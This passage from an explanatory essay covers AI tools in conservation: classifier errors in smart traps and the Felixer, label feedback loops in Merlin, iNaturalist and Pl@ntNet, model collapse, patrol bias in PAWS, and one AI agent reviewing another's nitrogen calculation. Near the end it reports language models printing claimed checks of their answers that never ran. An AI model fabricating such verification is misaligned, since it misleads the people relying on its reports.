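The best published numbers on the effect of full traps come from a simulation. Warburton and Gormley (2015), in *Optimising the Application of Multiple-Capture Traps for Invasive Species Management*, placed simulated rats at random around a grid of 4,200 trap sites. A rat's nightly chance of capture fell with its distance from the trap. The simulation ran for 30 nights, and no traps were emptied. With 11 rats per hectare, 98.2% of the single-capture traps caught a rat, but this removed only 32% of the rats. With one rat per hectare, 22% of the traps caught a rat, which removed 77% of the population.

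These figures allow a rough estimate of the danger to weka. If the traps fill at a steady rate over the month, the average trap is open about 24% of the time at the high rat density and about 89% at the low one. For 100 weka visits spread evenly over the month and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of dead weka is therefore about 0.24 when rats are abundant and 0.89 when they are scarce. Warburton and Gormley simulated neither weka nor classifiers, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that realistic trap spacing could produce a large part of the effect in the smart-trap study.

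A trap that resets itself doesn't fill up in this way. When Warburton and Gormley allowed 12 captures per trap, 95% of the traps caught five rats or fewer even at the highest density, so almost all would have been open all month. In the small model above, setting the reset time to zero removes the weka's protection from the beginning. With f at 1%, the weka then die out even if the traps detect only 10% of the rats. The error rate was already too high, but the harm was limited while the traps were full of rats. The smart-trap study's finding that a better classifier can do more harm is therefore mainly a risk for traps that take a long time to reset. A self-resetting trap with the same error rate would harm the weka sooner, and a careful pilot study would be more likely to detect it.

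### Self-resetting traps in New Zealand

New Zealand's newest AI traps reset themselves. One is the Multi-trap, which Critter Solutions developed with support from the Department of Conservation (DOC). Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* reports on the Multi-trap's use on Waiheke Island, where about 1,800 conventional traps have already caught most of the stoats. The remaining stoats have learned to avoid wooden trap boxes. The Multi-trap uses a camera and other sensors to identify an animal and check that it is in the right position for a humane kill. It springs only after identifying a target species three separate times, each time with confidence above a threshold that the user sets, usually about 95%.

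The trap can also record every encounter without killing anything. On Waiheke, the project spent several months recording local wildlife this way, including weka. Frank Lepera, who manages the stoat work there, says the trap never identified a weka or any other non-target animal as a target in that period. This is encouraging, but it is one operator's account, and a clean record means little unless it covers many weka visits. The inequality above uses the error rate per visit, which can't be estimated without knowing the number of visits.

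The classifier also replaces other safeguards. Helen Blackie, who leads research at Critter Solutions, told RNZ (2025) that species recognition had let the company move away from designs that deter non-target animals. A more open trap may attract the wary stoats that avoid boxes, but it may also attract more weka. If each bird visits twice as often, the highest error rate the population can survive halves. A fair comparison with an older trap would therefore count dead weka per month, because identification error rates do not reflect the extra visits.

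Another self-resetting trap, the AT520-AI, photographs an approaching animal in rapid succession and arms itself only after identifying it as a pest. According to Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain*, this protects curious birds such as kea, kākā, weka and kiwi. A manager involved with the trap told the NZ Herald that it can also alert other traps nearby when it recognises a pest. If an alert made those traps readier to fire, one classifier's mistake could increase the risk at several sites. The mistake would do much less harm if the alert only turned on their cameras and each trap still made its own identification.

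Long intervals between checks could delay any correction. In March 2026, DOC (2026) announced its first network of AI traps, around the huts on the Heaphy Track, a popular walking route. These traps need checking once a year, whereas existing types need it every month or every four months. The labour saved may let the department protect places that it could not otherwise afford to trap. But if staff relied on the yearly visit to find dead birds, a fault that began just after a check could kill weka for almost twelve months before anyone noticed. Remote reports with photographs would shorten the delay if someone looked at the photographs rather than just counting the classifier's labels.

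### Three readings of one weka

The Multi-trap's rule sounds like three checks. How much it helps depends on whether the three readings tend to fail together. Suppose that a single reading mistakes a weka for a target 1% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But if whatever caused the first error also causes the second and third, the chance stays at one in 100. Between these extremes, if each error makes the next one 50% likely, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400.

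In the small model, 300 weka make 7,500 visits a year. If the traps were open all the time, they would kill one weka in about 130 years at an error rate of one in a million. At one in 400, they would kill about 19 a year at first, and at one in 100, they would kill 75.

Readings taken moments apart are unlikely to be independent. The Multi-trap responds within fractions of a second, and the AT520-AI classifies each image in about a twentieth of a second. In that time the weka has hardly moved, the light is the same, and the same model processes each image. If the bird is wet, half hidden or very young, and the training images included few birds like it, all three readings may be wrong for the same reason. Repeating the reading removes errors that last for a single frame, such as motion blur, but removing the rest requires a source of information that fails for different reasons, such as a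 weight sensor.

The 95% threshold does not settle the question either, because it applies to a score the model calculates, and a score of 95% doesn't guarantee that the model is right 95% of the time. The useful measurement is how often real weka pass all three readings. The recording-only mode can measure this directly, without assuming that the readings are independent.

The rule can also make the trap miss animals it should catch. If one reading detects a rat 95% of the time and misses are independent, three readings in a row will all detect it only about 86% of the time. A rat that stays near the trap will probably get further readings, but a stoat that passes quickly may not, and the last few stoats are the main target on Waiheke.

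### Felixer in Australia

Australia has more field experience with automatic killing. The Felixer is a stationary device that recognises feral cats and sprays their fur with a gel containing the poison 1080, which they swallow when grooming. Early versions used only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and an algorithm that detected cat-like shape and movement. The device was designed for deserts, and when rangers moved it to rainforests and islands, it also fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, as the anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith describes in *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025). The makers then added a camera with a classifier.

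Rangers generally run the new version in camera-only mode for several months at each site, and switch on the poison only when it no longer mistakes other animals for cats. One national park employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm."

The Felixer differs from the smart trap in the study in two ways. First, its LiDAR and camera measure different things, so a wallaby that resembles a cat in outline may not resemble one in a photograph. Adding a different kind of sensor can catch more errors than adding a third photograph. Second, the Felixer's poison leaves some protection after a mistake, while a weka under a kill bar has none. Read (2019) found a low rate of false positives in larger kangaroos and wallabies and in poultry, and argues that kangaroos, wallabies and malleefowl should be unharmed because they tolerate 1080 well and groom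 less than cats do.

Trials have mostly measured how well the device chooses its targets and how many cats it removes. Moseby (2020) defined success in advance as more than 60% activation by targets and less than 5% by non-target animals. In that trial, according to Scimex, 20 Felixers killed 33 cats in six weeks, two thirds of the cats in a fenced area of 2,600 hectares. A 5% limit may be reasonable for animals that tolerate the poison, but for the weka in the small model, a 5% chance of death per visit would be about six times too high.

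Detection varies a lot between places. Hall (2023) reports that in a trial by the charity Bush Heritage, Felixers recognised 15 of 33 cats in photo-only mode and 16 of 52 when armed. They missed 55% and 69% of the cats, close to the 70% of rats that the trap releases at the start of the smart-trap scenario. Low detection is therefore a realistic starting point, and an agency facing it would have good reason to ask for a better classifier.

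*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) reports trials of Felixers set to a non-lethal mode, mostly in Tasmania, where some native carnivores are about the size of a cat. The devices recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals, including 528 by Tasmanian devils. The researchers recommend surveying the species at a site before arming any device, avoiding seasons when vulnerable young animals are present, and testing any added AI on devils and other non-target species. The advice on young animals matters for the calculation above because an error rate averaged over a year could hide a much higher one in the breeding season.

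Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, judged the device safe for intensively managed conservation sites but reported frequent technical faults that took up staff time. In Western Australia, an earlier trial reduced cat activity by up to 49% over 15 weeks. A trial of the version with AI ran there for just over a year across 2025 and 2026, according to South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*. Trials of a few weeks or months can show that a device kills cats and mostly spares other species, but are too short to show whether a slow-breeding native species declines over the following decade, as the weka do in the smart-trap study.

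### What field data could confirm or refute

The scenario keeps the error rate for weka at 1% while rat detection improves. In practice, that error rate could rise or fall, depending on how the manufacturer improves detection. Lowering the confidence threshold catches more rats but usually also kills more weka, which would make the outcome worse than in the scenario. Retraining on better images can reduce both missed rats and weka mistaken for rats, and the weka might then never be in danger.

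The harm also depends on weka continuing to visit the traps when rats are scarce. *Reliable detection of low-density Pacific rats by using camera trapping* provides some evidence that they would. Weka and stoats dominated the study's camera detections and interfered with its tracking tunnels, live traps and chew cards. The researchers thought this disturbance probably kept rats away from the devices. The plain account of the smart-trap model leaves out this link between the species. Weka would visit less if they learned to avoid the traps or if trappers mounted the traps higher on tree trunks, out of the flightless birds' reach.

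The complete disappearance of the rats is less realistic. Rats from outside usually move into a trapped area, and the survivors are harder to catch. The proceedings of a DOC meeting on rats report that over 90% of ship rats might take loose bait, but only 20% interacted with some enclosed traps. The presence of these remaining rats probably doesn't save the weka, because rats that avoid traps leave them open for the birds and go on taking eggs and chicks.

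Perhaps the most doubtful feature of the model is that nobody intervenes. Rangers who found several dead weka would normally switch the traps off or retrain the classifier, and doing so promptly could prevent the extinction. The model better describes a network that people rarely visit, or one where they see only the number of rats caught.

A field test could separate these possibilities by running single-capture and self-resetting traps with the same classifier in similar forests, alongside an area without traps. Cameras independent of the traps would record every visit by a rat or a weka, and whether the trap was open. If the study's explanation about reset time is correct, weka deaths per month should rise in the single-capture network as rats decline, while deaths per visit to an open trap stay about the same. In the self-resetting network, weka deaths per month should depend on how often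 weka visit and hardly at all on the number of rats. If weka deaths in the single-capture network did not rise even though the traps were open longer and weka kept visiting, the proposed mechanism would be wrong, or too weak to matter at that site.

Such a test need not kill any weka. In recording-only mode, software could log each decision to fire and treat the trap as full for a set period afterwards. This alone could not show how the populations respond to trapping, because the rats would survive too. Researchers could therefore remove rats by other means in one area and record how often the simulated traps "killed" a weka. To learn whether the real losses would be sustainable, they would also need to follow marked weka for several years and measure how many chicks survive with and without rats.

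## How a model's output gets into the data that later models learn from

A smart trap that mistakes a weka for a rat may also store a photograph of the weka labelled "rat". If the manufacturer retrains the classifier on such photographs without checking them, the next version learns to label some weka as rats, and every trap that runs it can repeat the mistake. A model can also shape later training data without labelling anything. The survey teams in the earlier example kept returning to the same frog ponds, and when rangers patrol where a model predicts poaching, most of the snares they find are there.

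### From a birdsong to a training set

The Cornell Lab of Ornithology in the United States runs Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and eBird, a database where birdwatchers submit sightings. Merlin's Sound ID feature turns a recording into a spectrogram, an image of pitch and volume over time, and a model identifies the species from that image.

Suppose a Red-eyed Vireo sings and Merlin suggests the less common Philadelphia Vireo, whose song is very similar. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* explains that the songs differ partly in rhythm, which may take longer to hear than the three seconds of sound the app analyses at a time. The user then decides whether to report the bird to eBird. If the species is unusual for the place or date, eBird flags the record, and a volunteer reviewer may email the user for evidence. If the user attaches the recording, it enters the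 Macaulay Library, an archive that Cornell uses to improve Merlin's Sound ID, according to eBird.

Before Cornell trains a model on a recording, someone has to mark the bird sounds in it. Crabtree writes in *Record Bird Sounds and Make Merlin Better!* that volunteers do this work and that each species needs at least 100 good recordings. *Utilizing Online and Open-Source Machine Learning Toolkits* (2023) instead mentions annotations by Cornell's own experts. An annotator who identifies the bird independently can correct a wrong label, but one who only marks where the sound begins and ends will leave the error in the training data.

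A false report without a recording can't enter the sound model's training set in this way. It might still affect Merlin, because the app also uses eBird's hundreds of millions of sightings. Enough false reports of Philadelphia Vireos in one county could make the species look more likely there.

Merlin's photo model, which Cornell trained on millions of photographs that birdwatchers had contributed through eBird, also checks every new photograph they upload. According to eBird, the model suggests another species only if it is confident that the reported bird is not in the picture and confident of an alternative that occurs in the region on that date. This can catch slips such as attaching a photograph to the wrong species, but not errors that the model shares with the user. If many training photographs of one sandpiper were labeled as another, the model would make the same mistake as the next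 user who confused the two, and the user would see no suggestion.

The rule also makes the suggestions always favour species that birdwatchers expect locally. When a rare bird stands in a flock of a common species, Merlin may name the common one, and eBird advises users to keep their own identification if they still believe it. If users accepted Merlin's answer instead, future versions would gradually have fewer correctly labelled photographs of rare birds to learn from.

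### More doubtful records, but no proof of worse models

Tim Carney, who checks eBird records in Maryland, used to email users about up to 50 uncommon species in a typical migration season. He told Audubon that his workload had grown dramatically in a couple of years, as more birders relied on Merlin's Sound ID. Thiele's *5 Cautionary Tips to Document Birds ID'd by Merlin App* reports a substantial increase in flagged records in Wisconsin, many of them from Merlin. Some errors are easy to spot, such as a Little Ringed Plover, a European bird, in Arkansas, but a false Philadelphia Vireo is much harder to reject in a state where the species occurs.

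These accounts show that reviewers have more work, but not how many errors get past them. Thiele thinks some of the flagged reports were probably correct. Merlin's project manager, Drew Weber, told Audubon that birdwatchers had probably overlooked Philadelphia Vireos before, and that the app also picks up high-pitched species that people with hearing loss miss. Jenna Curtis, the head of eBird, said Cornell was examining whether Merlin adds bias to the database or removes it. So the claim that such errors have degraded later models is still unproven. To test it, researchers could train one model with the records that Merlin influenced and another without them, then compare both on recordings that experts had identified without the app.

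Several safeguards interrupt the loop. eBird asks users to verify each suggestion independently and upload the recording, so that a reviewer can listen to the bird. Wisconsin's reviewers do not accept "identified with Merlin" as documentation. BirdWatch Ireland asks volunteers to submit only birds that they have confirmed by sight or hearing. Its countryside and wetland surveys still rely on human observers for now, partly because it doesn't yet know how wider use of such apps would affect its long-term results.

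That caution makes sense even if the app is always right. If Merlin helped observers detect twice as many goldcrests, the count would double with no change in the population, and a model of population trends could wrongly show a recovery. The drawback of the rule is that volunteers who can no longer hear high-pitched songs will go on missing them.

### How far label errors can build up

Suppose that 2% of the labels in a data set become newly wrong in each round of training, because people change some correct suggestions to wrong ones. The model also reproduces every wrong label it learned from, and people accept a fixed share of these inherited errors. Then

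next error rate = 2% + acceptance × present error rate

If people accept 80% of the inherited errors, an error rate of 2% in the first round rises to 3.6% in the second and 6.7% in the fifth. It eventually settles at 10%, which is the new error divided by one minus the loop gain, as in the earlier formula. It would settle at 4% if people accepted half of the inherited errors, and at 40% if they accepted 95%. More careful users can therefore improve the data a great deal even if the model stays the same, but people tend to accept automated suggestions without enough checking.

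The usual way to monitor such a system, comparing the final labels with the model's suggestions, would not show whether 4% or 10% of the labels were wrong. Once the error rate has settled, people correct 2% of the labels in each round and change another 2% from right to wrong, so the suggestion and the final label differ in 4% of cases at any acceptance rate below 100%. The agency would see 96% agreement in both situations. Only a check by someone who has not seen the model's suggestions could tell the two apart.

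The example assumes that the model learns every error. This is roughly right when people consistently confuse two similar species, but less so for scattered mistakes, which often have little effect on a model trained on many correct examples.

### Measurements from iNaturalist

iNaturalist suggests species using a model trained on its users' photographs and identifications. An observation becomes "research grade" when two thirds of the people who identify it agree on the species. *Determining Minnesota bee species' distributions and phenologies* notes that identifiers need no credentials, and expert taxonomists rechecked records from three difficult groups of bees for that study. Computer scientists often skip expert review. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) introduced a large training set that uses research-grade labels as ground truth. It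 cites a small informal check in which about 85% of such labels matched an expert's, and leaves open whether the accuracy of the whole archive is nearer 85% or 95%.

Bürger and Chory (2024), in *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist*, examined the history of 105,218 observations of paintbrushes, a group of about 200 wildflower species that even botanists struggle to tell apart. First identifications that came from the model matched the eventual research-grade label in 53.3% of cases, compared with 48.5% for other first identifications. Observations first identified by the model also reached research grade sooner, in a median of 3.5 days instead of nearly eight.

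This may be because the model gives better first guesses, which other users confirm quickly. Or some users may agree with whatever name they see, which would also raise the match rate and shorten the wait. Bürger and Chory treated the final label as correct without rechecking it, so an error that the model and the community shared would count as a success. People also chose whether to use the model, so the two groups may have photographed different plants. A better test would hide the suggestion from a random half of identifiers and have botanists judge both sets of labels.

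*iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes users confirming wrong suggestions, typically European or North American species for snails photographed in Brazil, but gives no rate. Rare species may be especially vulnerable to such errors. One of Idaho's rarest paintbrushes grows in a single population, and users often misidentify it as a more common relative. Only 10 of its 31 observations since 2021 had reached research grade. With so few accepted photographs, the next model has little to learn the species from and may keep suggesting its relatives.

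Older records contain errors too. *Quantifying error in occurrence data* compared iNaturalist with digitised herbarium specimens from the south-eastern United States. According to Bürger and Chory's summary, the error rates did not differ significantly, although the herbarium specimens had slightly more misidentifications. These studies measure one pass through the loop and do not follow errors from one version of the model to the next.

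### Giving the model a vote

Pl@ntNet, an app for identifying plants, has studied what would happen if its model could vote on the labels used to train its successor. The platform gives experienced users more weight. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, give the formula

weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

where n is the number of species that the user has identified correctly. Species in other people's photographs count for a tenth as much as those in the user's own. A label becomes valid for training when the votes for it weigh at least 2 in total and make up at least 70% of all the weight cast. A newcomer's vote weighs 0.74, and someone who has identified eight species can validate a label alone.

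A model can process every photograph, so its count of correctly identified species grows much faster than any person's. Suppose it has correctly identified 5,000 species in other people's photographs, which gives it an n of 500 and a weight of 19.6. A botanist who has photographed and identified 100 species has a weight of 8.2. If they disagree, the model has just over 70% of the weight, so its answer becomes a valid training label. Lefort and colleagues found that the model overpowered human users in this way, and warn of "a dangerous feedback loop" in which each model learns mostly from the previous one.

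Lefort and colleagues therefore tried giving the model's vote a fixed weight of 1.7, which is too small for the model to validate its own answers but large enough to challenge inexperienced users. In a test on 26,811 observations identified by recognised botanists, they got the best results by counting its vote only when its confidence was at least 0.7. However, the model was overconfident in its strongest predictions on observations where users disagreed, so they advise recalibrating its scores before using this rule.

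The test used votes already in the database and did not retrain the model over several generations. The fixed weight also applies only to the model's direct vote. Pl@ntNet shows users its suggestions before they choose a species, so the model may also influence human votes. If three newcomers accept the same wrong suggestion, their combined weight is 2.2 and the label becomes valid, although all three votes repeat a single error by the model.

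### Model collapse

Later versions of a model can lose information even if nobody mislabels a record. Suppose a data set holds 1,000 plant records, three of them of a rare orchid. A model learns the exact share of each species and generates 1,000 new records at random in those proportions. Each later model does the same, training only on the previous model's records. There is a 5% chance that the first new set contains no orchids, and about a 60% chance that they disappear within ten rounds. Once they are gone, later models cannot generate them. A species that starts with 30 records has less than a 1% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. In genetics, a similar process called drift causes small populations to lose rare gene variants by chance.

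This is a simple case of model collapse, the loss of rare cases and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Researchers usually trace the finding to Shumailov and colleagues (2024). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

In the best-known reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue that collapse depends on replacing the real data with model output. When they kept the original data and added each model's output to it, collapse did not occur. In the orchid example, the three original records would stay in every training set, so the species could become rarer in the data but never disappear.

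Later work supports the reply with some reservations. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated real and generated data still performs worse than one trained on real data alone, because the generated share becomes so large. In other studies it reviews, keeping that share small prevented collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports that adding new real data in every round also prevents collapse.

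These results apply only partly to wildlife monitoring. They come from generative models, which produce entire texts or images, whereas a photograph on iNaturalist is real and only its label may come from a model. Each new photograph adds information that no earlier model had, which makes total collapse less likely. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues always sampled their generated data at random, and had not yet studied models that give the same output every time for the same input, such as a classifier that always reports its most likely species. If such a classifier labelled every uncertain vireo as the more common species, the rarer one would disappear from those records much faster than it would through random sampling.

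Keeping the original data is also less effective in ecology, because the data go out of date. A verified record from 2005 will always show what a species looks like, but it may no longer show where the species lives. Models of distribution and abundance therefore need new independent surveys, while an archive can be enough for models that identify species by appearance.

### When advice changes the landscape

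Legal scholarship has extended this concern to the land itself. When managers carry out an intervention that an AI system recommended, the system's output becomes part of the landscape. A later model trained on data from that landscape is then, the argument goes, partly learning from the earlier system, which risks model collapse and "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier knowledge when a model trains on new data.

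In a hypothetical planting scheme, a tree species grows equally well on wet and dry slopes, but a model recommends wet ones, so foresters plant 900 seedlings on wet slopes and 100 on dry ones. Half survive in both places, and a later survey finds 450 trees on wet slopes and 50 on dry ones. If the two kinds of slope cover equal areas, a habitat model that uses only this survey will rate wet slopes as nine times as suitable. If foresters follow that model's advice, later surveys will be skewed in the same way.

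The comparison with model collapse fails in one respect, because the 500 trees are real. A model's predictions of where the trees stand will be right, and only its explanation of why they stand there will be wrong. Planting can also expose bad advice in a way that generated text can't. If dry slopes had been better, more of the 100 seedlings planted there would have survived. Foresters can see this if they record how many seedlings they planted in each place, including those that died. But if they follow the next model's advice and plant every seedling on wet slopes, they will get no further evidence about dry slopes, and no analysis of the new data can correct the mistake.

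Forgetting is a danger mainly when an agency retrains only on recent data. Lippi found a similar problem in simulated machine control. A network that kept adjusting to its latest observation followed the current motion well but lost what it had learned about other conditions. Lippi suggests storing past data for reuse. He also describes an "identifiability trap", in which a controller keeps a system so steady that the data no longer show how the system behaves. The fishery forecaster's archive had the same flaw.

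The argument is therefore most plausible for plantations, farms and small reserves, where managers could follow a model's advice across most of the area. A large wild landscape would still have untouched places for comparison. In both settings the argument rests on analogy, and Lippi's simulated oscillator comes closest to testing it among the works discussed here.

### Patrols that find what they look for

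A model's advice can bias data without changing the landscape, by influencing where people look. This problem has been studied in more detail in policing than in conservation. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents a crime database as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which record more crime.

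If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on early chance. If the model starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, although its share in proportion to crime would be only 52.4%.

The second district can take a very long time to draw nearly all the patrols. If the districts start with equal numbers of records and the police never delete any, the second district's records grow roughly as the first district's to the power 1.1. It would get 90% of the patrols only after the first district's records had multiplied about 3.5 billion times. With rates this close, early luck matters far more in practice than the difference between them. A larger difference or deleting old records speeds the process up. Ensign and colleagues simulated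 two districts of Oakland, California, with 1% of the records deleted each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the police go, but Ensign and colleagues emphasise that these reports reduce the error without removing it. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives the 11% district 53.6% of the patrols, which is very close to the correct 52.4%. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Conservation has fewer such reports, since hardly anyone reports a wire snare deep in a park.

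The proposed correction removes the rest of the error by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to the first district, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the second. Each district then adds records to the database at 0.09 times its crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second). Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the patrol rate serves the same purpose and wastes less data. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right shares. The method still assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate, and it can't correct for places that nobody patrols.

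### What PAWS did about patrol bias

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching and plans patrol routes. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) used patrol records from two parks in Uganda and from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers had covered the parks unevenly and never visited many one-kilometre squares.

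A recorded snare is firm evidence of poaching, but finding nothing means less if the patrol was short. Suppose that poachers use 30% of squares, and that each kilometre rangers walk in one of those squares gives them a 20% chance of finding signs of poaching. If rangers find nothing in a square after one kilometre, the chance that poachers use it is still 26%. If they still find nothing after ten, it is about 4%. PAWS handles this by training several classifiers, each with a different threshold for patrol effort. It trains each one on every square with signs of poaching, but leaves out squares where rangers found nothing and patrol effort was below the threshold. It then combines the classifiers to make a prediction.

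Xu and colleagues tested the predictions in areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, because better use of old records doesn't show whether the predictions hold there. They did not tell the rangers which areas the model rated as high, medium or low risk. Each park had two trials. The researchers recorded the distance walked but did not use it in their comparison. The last column below divides the finds by that distance.

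| Park and predicted risk | Squares with signs of poaching | Share of patrolled squares | Squares with signs per 100 km walked or ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 23 of 54 | 43% | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 12 of 55 | 22% | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 3 of 23 | 13% | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 21 of 64 | 33% | 12 |
| Srepok, medium | 7 of 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Srepok, low | None | 0% | 0 |

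The Srepok result is strong because rangers covered similar distances in all three risk groups. In Murchison Falls, rangers covered about twice as much ground per square in high-risk areas as in the others, even though they didn't know the ratings. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model agrees with the rangers' own judgement, but the extra searching could also explain part of the difference in results. The figures per 100 km probably overcorrect for this, since a square counts only once however many snares it contains. Still, they leave the advantage of high-risk over medium-risk areas there in doubt.

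During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. That comparison has no control group, and snares may have accumulated in places that rangers rarely visited. A test in north-east China gives some reason for caution. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers there found 22 snares in two days on routes through seldom-patrolled areas, but only seven in 34 patrols over the following winter. The rangers attributed the drop to stricter anti-poaching policy.

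The route planner in PAWS may work against the effort to reduce bias. It scores each square as

chance of a find × (1 − caution × uncertainty)

With caution set to 1, a square with a 40% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.20. A better-known square with a 25% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.225, so the planner ranks it higher. The planner penalizes uncertainty because rangers want to remove as many snares as they can. But the uncertain square stays uncertain if nobody goes there. Xu and colleagues note that managers could use the same uncertainty map to choose where to collect new data.

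The researchers also report that the cautious routes increase snare detection by an average of 30%. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it on patrols. They scored both the cautious and ordinary routes with the formula that the cautious routes were designed to maximise, so the cautious routes were almost certain to score at least as well.

### Predictions that change what they predict

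Patrols may also change what poachers do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they forecast. Some are self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction. Others are self-negating, as when a hospital gives extra care to a patient predicted to be at high risk of returning, and the patient stays well. In conservation, a forecast that a small population will die out could fulfil itself if it led an agency to stop protecting that population.

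A poaching forecast tends to produce records that support it, because rangers search where it predicts poaching. It also tends to make itself less accurate, because poachers avoid the rangers. A season without snares after heavy patrolling could mean that the forecast was wrong, that the patrols deterred poachers, or that the poachers moved to a neighbouring square. PAWS includes the previous season's patrol effort in each square, so it can learn some of the deterrent effect, but that input describes only the square itself and would not show where the poachers went.

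Managers could separate these explanations by sending some patrols to places chosen at random. Suppose a park has 400 blocks and rangers make 200 single-block patrols each season, with four seasons a year. If they reserve a tenth of the patrols for random blocks, each block has about a 5% chance of such a visit per season, or one visit every five years on average. This is too rare to track a single block, but 80 random visits a year would give an estimate of poaching across the whole park that does not depend on the model's recommendations. If the model is right, however, those 20 patrols a season will on average remove fewer snares than they would have in the places it recommends.

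## What happens when one AI checks another's environmental work

Random patrols are a useful check on a poaching model because the model does not choose where they go. Written assessments, such as an estimate of the pollution in a river, have no obvious equivalent, so an agency might have one AI check another. The agency would probably use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code. An agent built on such a model can also search databases, run calculations and pass on the results. In a simple chain, a calculation agent retrieves the evidence and works out a figure, a review agent checks it, and a planning agent turns it into a recommendation. The value of the review depends mostly on the information the review agent receives.

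### A nitrogen load in the wrong unit

Suppose an agency wants to keep the nitrogen in a river below 600 kg a day. A laboratory finds 9.3 mg of nitrate per litre, and 2.5 cubic metres of water flow past every second. The load is the amount that passes in a day, or concentration × flow × time. One milligram per litre equals one gram per cubic metre, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the load in kilograms is

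9.3 × 2.5 × 86,400 / 1,000 = about 2,010

That is the load of nitrate. Nitrogen makes up 14/62 of nitrate's weight, so the river carries about 454 kg of nitrogen a day, well within the limit. But the calculation agent misses the words "as nitrate" in the heading of the laboratory's table. Its summary gives a concentration of 9.3 mg/L and a load of 2,010 kg of nitrogen a day.

A review agent that receives only this summary can repeat the multiplication and will also get 2,010. Milligrams per litre is a normal unit for nitrogen, and the concentration is plausible for a river in farmland, so the review agent approves the figure. If it also had the laboratory's table, it could compare the heading with the summary and make the missing conversion. Rerunning the calculation agent's code would not help, because the mistake happened before the arithmetic.

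The planning agent receives a figure that has apparently passed a check, and recommends cutting the load by 70%, from 2,010 to 600 kg. Suppose farmers achieve this by taking land out of production. The true load falls from 454 to about 136 kg. Next year's calculation repeats the mistake and gives 600 kg, so the plan appears to have met its target. An error that multiplies every figure by the same factor does not affect percentage changes, so watching the trend cannot reveal it.

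The opposite mistake would harm the river. If the laboratory had already reported its result as nitrogen and the calculation agent converted it again, a true load of 2,010 kg would appear as 454 kg, and nobody would act.

### Calculations that models had to run

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models calculate when working alone. The researchers took 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. In one, the model must calculate the concentration of sulphur dioxide over a city from the city's size and emissions and the wind speed. Each model wrote a short program, which the researchers ran. They then compared the output with a reference answer, allowing a 5% difference. Most earlier tests graded only the final written answer, which cannot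 show whether the model did the calculation it described.

The table shows results for the five models that also took a later set of trick questions, or "traps". With the reasoning setting on, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The trap columns count only traps based on a problem the model had solved in its original form.

| Model | Problems solved, with reasoning | Problems solved, without | Traps failed, with reasoning | Traps failed, without |
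|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 90.8% | 3% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | – | 3% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.1% | 81.7% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 88.5% | 79.4% | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 76.9% | 63.4% | 29% | 36% |

The older Qwen-2.5-72B scored lowest among the general-purpose models, at 41.1%. Two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate questions, solved 3.1% and 0.8%, largely because they often failed to write a working program.

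Ran and colleagues also built 131 problems in hydrology, environmental chemistry, ecology and soil mechanics. Five models ranked in the same order as before, and GPT-5.5 without reasoning solved 93%. Only 19 of these problems were in ecology, so each one is worth about five percentage points of a model's ecology score.

Running the programs exposed failures that reading the text would have missed. In one response, ClimateGPT-70B printed what looked like two separate checks of its answer, both giving 0.05, but neither had taken place. A review agent that read only the response would have seen two checks that agreed. When the researchers ran the model's program, it returned 0.2333, and the correct answer was 1.29.

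The researchers confirmed ten such fabrications, eight by ClimateGPT and two by Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none by the leading models, but they searched the responses only for certain kinds of wording, so the true number could be higher.

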